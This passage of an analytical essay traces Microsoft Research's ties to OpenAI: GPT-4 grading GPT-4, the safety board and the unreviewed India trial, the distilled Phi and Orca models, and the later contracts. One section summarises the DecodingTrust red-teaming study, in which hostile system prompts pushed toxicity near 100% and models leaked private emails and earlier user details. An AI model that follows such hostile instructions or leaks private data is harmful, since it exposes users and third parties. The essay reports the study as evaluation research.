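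Using GPT-4 as the grader adds a further problem, because a model that tends to produce a certain kind of harmful text may also be bad at recognising it. Bing ran on GPT-4, so when Microsoft tested Bing this way, one copy of GPT-4 was grading replies from another. Any weakness that came from OpenAI's training could affect both the reply and the grade. Using another company's model as the grader, which the system allows, would make such shared errors less likely. The human check also helps, but only with the kinds of harm and conversation in the sample.

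GPT-4 also flagged defects that weren't there, sometimes citing text that was not in the conversation. Its grade for the same conversation could vary between runs, so the researchers ran it several times and used the most common result. They advised treating the measured rate of harmful content as a lower bound because they considered missing a harm worse than raising a false alarm. That is a sensible reason for caution, but the figure is not a true lower bound, since false alarms could push it above the real rate.

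The paper lists its authors' affiliation only as Microsoft. Its authors include Hamid Palangi, who had worked on the *Sparks* paper, and Hanna Wallach, who spoke at the Microsoft Research Forum, so the lab's researchers were probably involved. However, the paper does not present the system as the lab's work.

### Publishing unfavourable results about GPT-4

Much of this work was internal, and Microsoft decided what to release. A better test of the lab's independence is whether its scientists could publish unfavorable findings about OpenAI's models. Wang, Chen and colleagues published such findings in *DecodingTrust* (2023), three months after GPT-4's release.

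The researchers compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on eight aspects of trustworthiness. Five were toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, ethics and fairness. The other three were how well the models handled text altered to fool them, unfamiliar styles and topics, and misleading examples in the prompt. The researchers used existing benchmarks and added hostile instructions of their own. To test for toxic language, for example, they wrote 33 system prompts, which are standing instructions like Bing's metaprompt.

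GPT-4 generally did better than GPT-3.5 on the standard benchmarks but often did worse under hostile instructions. Such instructions could raise either model's toxicity probability from below 32% to almost 100%, and GPT-4 was more likely to follow a system prompt containing instructions to misbehave. Wang and colleagues suggested that this was because GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely. If they are right, the ability that made GPT-4 suitable for Bing, where it had to follow a long metaprompt, also made it easier to misuse.

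The privacy results were also poor. The models could reveal email addresses from their training data, which included messages from the energy company Enron. They also leaked private details that a user had mentioned earlier in a conversation. Small changes in wording affected whether they revealed a secret. They would reveal one told "confidentially" but not one told "in confidence".

*DecodingTrust*, a Microsoft Research blog post about the study, repeated these findings. It added that the research team had worked with Microsoft's product groups to confirm that the weaknesses did not affect current customer-facing services, partly because finished products have their own safeguards. The team had also shared the results with OpenAI, which noted the weaknesses in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's risks.

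There is some reason to believe the reassurance, because Microsoft writes Bing's metaprompt and an ordinary user cannot simply replace it with a hostile one. But hostile text from the user remained a threat, and the post gives no test results for any product and says nothing specific about applications that customers build themselves. When Microsoft began offering GPT-4 through Azure in March 2023, it included a safety system that checked inputs and outputs, but the company relied on customers to follow its guidance in designing their own applications. Bo Li of the University of Illinois, one of the study's leaders, told Stanford HAI that the models were "not trustworthy enough for critical jobs yet".

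*DecodingTrust* shows that Microsoft let its researchers co-author findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and publicised them. The study won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of research on trustworthy language models, calls it one of the first broad evaluations of proprietary models. Still, it was a fairly easy test of the lab's freedom. All the lead authors were at the University of Illinois. Of the 19 authors, one gave Microsoft as his employer and another had done part of the work while at Microsoft Research. They tested versions of the models from March 2023, after GPT-4's public release, so the universities could probably have published much the same study without Microsoft. A critical paper based on a model that only Microsoft and OpenAI could use would be a harder test.

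### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint body, the Deployment Safety Board, to review powerful models before release. In a document for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said the companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021. They had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff from both companies recorded the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The board had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft then did a separate review of each product, with its additional safeguards in place.

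The document does not name the board's members, give the number from each company, or mention Microsoft Research in connection with the board. The lab's scientists may have helped prepare the records, but there is no public evidence that any of them had a vote.

Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had accused Microsoft of testing an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

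Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, initially denied this. In the first version of the article, which NZ Herald reprinted, he said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft reversed its position after publication. Shaw then said that Bing had run "a small flight", or limited trial, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later.

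In February 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson had seemed to confirm to Futurism that the company had tested a chatbot before the launch. Semafor criticised Microsoft at the time for not disclosing the tests in India or what it had learned from them. The company did not admit that an early GPT-4 was involved until 16 months later. Shaw attributed the correction to "more research", so his mistake may have been honest. If so, Microsoft did not have a ready record of where it had used one of the most closely guarded models in the industry.

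Altman did not mention the incident to OpenAI's directors during many hours of briefings, according to a New Yorker investigation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. One director, Tasha McCauley, learned of it when an employee took her aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach".

The India trial probably did little damage. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the model itself was not a huge risk. She was concerned about the precedent, because the companies would need reliable procedures when models became more powerful. The rules were apparently open to dispute inside OpenAI as well. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer,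 said Altman had not been truthful with her about whether a new model needed the board's review. In India, Microsoft did not bring the model to the board or wait for its answer, and a board of this kind can only work if the companies do both.

### Who does the safety work inside Microsoft

By late 2023 Microsoft had divided the work among several groups. Its AI Red Team, formed in 2018 and independent of the product groups, was taking on testing for all high-risk generative AI products. Staff in each product group worked with the Office of Responsible AI to apply the company's rules. Hard decisions went to a Responsible AI Council under Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, which included people from research, engineering and policy.

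Lee described the same change from the lab's side, saying Microsoft had gone from a single responsible AI organisation to making the work part of every engineering group, as well as its finance, security and legal departments. This suggests products now depend less on the lab's researchers than the first version of Bing did. Lee hoped the lab could return to studying AI's effects on society openly and with outside partners. Neither account shows what part, if any, Microsoft Research plays in checking the OpenAI models that Microsoft uses today.

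## How far the lab could build models of its own

In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to put another $10 billion into OpenAI, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the early 1980s IBM built its personal computer around an operating system from Microsoft, then a small outside supplier, and Microsoft ended up with the better business. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* treats the email as proof that Nadella feared for the company's survival. That may overstate his concern, but he clearly understood the risk of relying on a partner for the central technology before he agreed to the largest investment.

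Musk's lawyer presented the email when Nadella testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. GeekWire reported that Nadella called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so OpenAI got scarce computing power that Microsoft's own AI teams could have used. Nadella said Microsoft was in effect outsourcing much of the work on its core intellectual property, and that he had wanted it to have access to the results while it kept building its own knowledge.

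Nadella did not say which teams were short of computing power. The best evidence that Microsoft Research was among them comes from John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who helped set up the lab's AI Frontiers group in 2023. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) recalled that a lack of computing power often severely limited the group of about 50 people. He thought that research after ChatGPT needed organised teams, because one person working alone on a clever idea would finish too late and could not build strong enough comparisons to convince anyone.

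### Small models trained on OpenAI's output

In September 2023 The Information reported that Lee had told researchers to work on conversational models that would be cheaper to run than GPT-4. Every GPT-4 answer cost money, and Microsoft was adding the model to products with more than a billion users. Summaries of the story differ on how many people were involved. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft hedges its bets, seeking more cost-effective AI models* (2023) says "some" of the company's 1,500 AI researchers, while The Decoder's *Generative AI is expensive, and Microsoft needs to cut costs* says "many". They agree more closely that Lee assigned most of the research division's roughly 2,000 Nvidia graphics processors to the effort.

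Developers can make a cheaper model through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. They send the large model many questions, collect its answers and adjust the small model until it tends to write similar answers. The small model may learn to sound like the large one without learning to solve the problems.

Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft Research tried to avoid this in *Orca* (2023). They prompted ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their reasoning as well as give answers, then trained a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family on about five million responses from ChatGPT, followed by one million from GPT-4. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored 49.7%, just ahead of ChatGPT's 48.9% but far behind GPT-4's 67.4%. Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, scored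 23.3%. The explanations probably account for part of the gap between Orca and Vicuna, but Orca was also trained on many more examples.

The comparison also calls for caution because BIG-Bench Hard is a selection from BIG-bench, and Bubeck's group had found that GPT-4 could reproduce that test suite's identifying code. If GPT-4 had seen the questions, some of what it learned from them could have reached Orca through GPT-4's explanations. This would have happened indirectly, since the researchers took their prompts from a different collection, but nobody could rule it out without access to OpenAI's training data.

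*Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), by Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft Research, used OpenAI's models differently. Its authors, who included Bubeck and Eldan, wanted to know whether a very small model could write good computer code if its training data were good enough. They built the data in three parts:

1. GPT-4 rated a sample of existing code for its educational value. The researchers used the ratings to train a simple filter, which selected about 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a much larger collection.
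2. GPT-3.5 wrote nearly 1 billion tokens of new textbook material. Text of this kind, written by a model instead of collected from people, is called synthetic data.
3. GPT-3.5 also wrote about 180 million tokens of short Python exercises with solutions, which the researchers saved for a final round of training.

The result was phi-1, which has 1.3 billion parameters. Training it took four days on eight chips, so a lab with little computing power could do it. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard test of Python programming. StarCoder, an open model about 12 times larger with well over 100 times as much training data, solved 33.6%.

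Before the final round, phi-1 had solved only 29%. The exercises that raised its score had the same form as HumanEval, in which a model reads a description of a function and writes the code for it. This raised the suspicion of contamination, that GPT-3.5 had written exercises closely resembling the test questions. Gunasekar and colleagues searched for such exercises, removed more than 40% of the set and retrained the model, which still beat StarCoder. That is good evidence that copied questions do not explain the whole result, though practising the test's format would raise a score without any copying.

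The later Phi models also drew suspicion. Rylan Schaeffer, then a doctoral student at Stanford, mocked the approach in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need* (2023), a spoof paper about a tiny model that gets perfect scores because it was trained on the tests. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a popular benchmark. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), they listed Phi among the model families that appeared to have overfitted, meaning that the models did worse on the new problems than on the familiar ones. The models could still solve many of the new problems, so their ability was real, but the published scores exaggerated it.

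### Did small models make Microsoft less dependent?

Microsoft's own models reduced its costs by handling some questions that it would otherwise have sent to OpenAI's model. According to *Cost Containment for Generative AI*, distilled models were already running in Bing Chat by autumn 2023. SiliconANGLE described a Bing mode in which Microsoft's Turing models answered easy questions and passed harder ones to GPT-4.

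The lab's own models did less to reduce Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI's research. Orca and phi-1 both learned from OpenAI's models, and *Cost Containment for Generative AI* credits the partnership with giving Microsoft unique access to those models' outputs. OpenAI's ordinary terms forbid customers from using outputs to develop competing models. Orca was also built on a Meta model. Microsoft reportedly considered selling Orca through Azure, but Meta's licence was an obstacle.

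A small model can surpass its teacher at some tasks. Microsoft followed phi-1 with Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) in December 2023, the Phi-3 family in 2024 and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 in December 2024. GPT-4o generated much of Phi-4's training data, yet Phi-4 outscored it by 56.1% to 50.6% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. This can happen because developers can discard the teacher's wrong answers and train only on the good ones. When reasoning models appeared, Microsoft needed a new teacher, so it trained Phi-4-reasoning, released in spring 2025, on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini.

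### Bubeck's departure and the outsourcing charge

By then the Phi line no longer belonged only to the lab. In early 2024 Microsoft moved Bubeck and several other leading researchers from its research organisation to a new generative AI team, which reported to Scott. The Decoder reported that the team was meant to develop smaller and cheaper conversational models. The lab lost some of its best people because their research looked useful to the business.

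Bubeck left Microsoft for OpenAI in October 2024. GeekWire noted that OpenAI had recently opened an office in Bellevue, close to Microsoft's headquarters, which made it easier for other employees to follow. At OpenAI he returned to the kind of work he had done in *Sparks*. *Early Science Acceleration Experiments with GPT-5* (2025), which he wrote with Eldan, Sellke and others, collects cases in which GPT-5 helped scientists with unsolved problems, including four new results in mathematics. As in *Sparks*, the cases are hand-picked successes, but a new proof is easier to judge than the earlier paper's unicorn drawings because other mathematicians can check it.

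The same week that Bubeck's move became public, GeekWire published Microsoft's response to whether it was outsourcing long-term AI research to OpenAI. Microsoft said it saw no such risk. It cited its long history in the field and its efforts to make models better, faster and cheaper, and gave Megatron-Turing and the Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 families as examples of its own models. It also said Microsoft Research was exploring alternative designs for AI models.

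The examples are weaker than they sound. Megatron-Turing, with 530 billion parameters, shows that Microsoft could take part in training a very large model, but the company built it with Nvidia in 2021, before it directed so much of its computing to OpenAI. The Phi models are small, and they learned from OpenAI's models. Nadella's later testimony also fits badly with the company's denial, although he was speaking of core intellectual property and the denial answered a question about long-term research. Microsoft could have bought its main models from OpenAI while still paying its own scientists to do long-term research.

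Nathan Myhrvold, who helped create the lab as Microsoft's technology chief, defended the decision to invest in OpenAI. He told GeekWire that people in any organisation will ask to have the $10 billion themselves, which he called a perfectly rational argument. But he thought the investment had been good for everyone, because it showed what was possible and drew billions more into OpenAI's competitors. His defence was about the progress of AI in general and left open what Microsoft's own researchers could have done with the money.

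The lab kept working on subjects that had little to do with OpenAI. AI Engineer's *Microsoft Research* describes Aurora, a model of the weather and the Earth's systems that researchers use for forecasting and for work on climate and energy. Microsoft has also spent years on quantum computing, and its design reached the final stage of a US defence programme that examines whether such machines can be scaled up to a useful size. In Albergotti's *Microsoft research chief on the importance of self-disruption* (2025), Lee says such bets are difficult because a successful internal disruption harms the company's existing business, but if a competitor does it first, the lab takes the blame for missing it.

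AI Frontiers also continued to do basic research on language models. In 2026 Langford and his co-authors proposed a modified transformer that passes more information between its steps. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) reports that it did as well, or nearly as well, as a standard transformer trained on about 50% more text. Their models had one billion parameters, fewer than phi-1. This advantage might shrink or disappear at the size of a commercial model, and a group short of computing power would struggle to test that.

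### What the contracts allowed

Before October 2025, the agreements with OpenAI also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently and capped the computation it could use to train a model, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," said Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who joined Microsoft from the start-up Inflection in March 2024 to run Microsoft AI, a division separate from Microsoft Research.

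The cap probably mattered much more to Suleyman's division than to the lab. In 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft was training MAI-1, a model with roughly 500 billion parameters. A year later Microsoft AI used about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train MAI-1-preview, according to Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*. Microsoft did both under the old contract. If it kept to the terms, the cap allowed models far larger than Phi, and a lab with 2,000 chips would have run out of computing power long before reaching it. The ban on pursuing AGI is harder to assess because its wording is not public.

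Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the terms of their partnership in October 2025 and again in April 2026. OpenAI (2025) published a summary of the first agreement, and Microsoft published a summary of the second.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and products | Microsoft's rights run through 2032 and include models made after AGI; exclusivity lasts until AGI | Licence through 2032, now non-exclusive |
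| Research IP | Microsoft's rights last until an expert panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No mention |
| AGI built by Microsoft | Allowed, alone or with others; compute thresholds apply if it uses OpenAI's technology before anyone has declared AGI | No mention |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030 whatever the technology does, up to a total cap |

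The thresholds in the 2025 agreement are "significantly larger" than the systems developers were then using to train leading models, so Microsoft could train on much larger systems than those without reaching the thresholds. The thresholds also do not apply if Microsoft builds AGI without OpenAI's technology.

Research IP means OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models and systems, including models intended only for research or internal use. It excludes the architecture, the weights (the trained values of a model's parameters) and the code for running and fine-tuning a model, to which Microsoft has separate rights. The methods may be the most valuable part for a research lab, since the weights do not reveal how to repeat the training that produced them. Neither summary describes any particular right for Microsoft Research to see these methods, so its access would depend on what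 Microsoft allows internally.

It is unclear whether the right to research IP survived the 2026 amendment. Terms that an amendment does not change normally stay in force, which suggests that the right continues. But the companies removed AGI as the trigger for ending the revenue payments and may have changed other terms that depended on it. Suleyman's remarks to staff in October 2026 show that Microsoft still had confidential technical information about OpenAI's models, but it could have obtained this through its licence to the models themselves.

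### Microsoft AI takes over the large models

Nine days after the companies announced the 2025 agreement, Suleyman formed a "superintelligence" team to build frontier models inside Microsoft AI, a separate division from Microsoft Research. He told Goldman and Kahn that it would take several years before Microsoft was fully on that path. His chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, had come with him from Inflection, and the team had recruited from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. By August 2026 Ali Farhadi, formerly head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, led the team. Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft 2.5* that Farhadi described self-sufficiency as a long-term mission.

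In June 2026 Microsoft AI released seven models, which Suleyman (2026) described in *Building a hill-climbing machine* as developed in-house. One was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model whose developers took nearly the opposite approach to Phi's. Microsoft AI (2026) used no text written by language models in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and tried to remove any such text from the data it collected. Researchers whose comments Latent Space collected said the developers also did not use distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another, at any stage. Avoiding distillation keeps the other model's errors out of the new one. It may also help contractually, since a model that never learned from OpenAI's outputs is less likely to count as using OpenAI's technology.

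Microsoft AI announced a larger model, MAI-Base-2, on 15 October. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion for each token. Suleyman told employees that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing power to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which relays a Business Insider story in Chinese. The comparison measured how well each model predicts patterns in data before the later training that makes it useful to customers. Outsiders cannot check the comparison because it was private. If it is right, Microsoft's gap with OpenAI is much smaller than the several years Scott saw between Microsoft and Google in 2019, although OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.

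Microsoft AI mostly competed on price in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (November 2026). It advertised a coding model with 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's quality at about 40% of the cost, and a security model that beat GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark for less than 2% of the cost per task. Lee's researchers had been pursuing the same goal three years earlier with far fewer chips.

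Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that Microsoft earned $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of its total. That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices. Microsoft may need less from OpenAI as a supplier if it builds better models of its own, but those models do not replace OpenAI as a customer.

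### The lab in 2026

Igor Tsyganskiy succeeded Lee as head of Microsoft Research in March 2026 while remaining Microsoft's chief information security officer, a job he had held since 2023. Lee became president of Microsoft Science, which he said would let him manage less and concentrate on technical work, beginning with AI simulations of patients and laboratories. Stiffler (2026), in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, reported on 1 October that Lee was leaving the company. He plans to advise the Mercedes Formula 1 team on AI, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft’s top science exec is leaving to fulfill a childhood dream*.

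Microsoft made a larger change to the lab's model-building in early September, when it moved AI Frontiers into Microsoft AI. Langford saw a case for the move, because each organisation was ahead of the other in some areas and he knew of at least four separate efforts at Microsoft to build software for training models. But he found his approach incompatible with that of Microsoft AI's leaders from Inflection, which he described as "scaling, and aggressively not research". He conceded that bigger models make better predictions and that, for a business, the returns to scale are more predictable than those to research. He left Microsoft after finding places for the people who worked for him.

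Langford was unhappy with the move, so his account of Microsoft AI's philosophy may be unfair. The detailed technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 suggests that the division does a good deal of research. EconoTimes reported that Microsoft Research's page on AI Frontiers says the group will continue its work on agents and models under Ece Kamar after the move.
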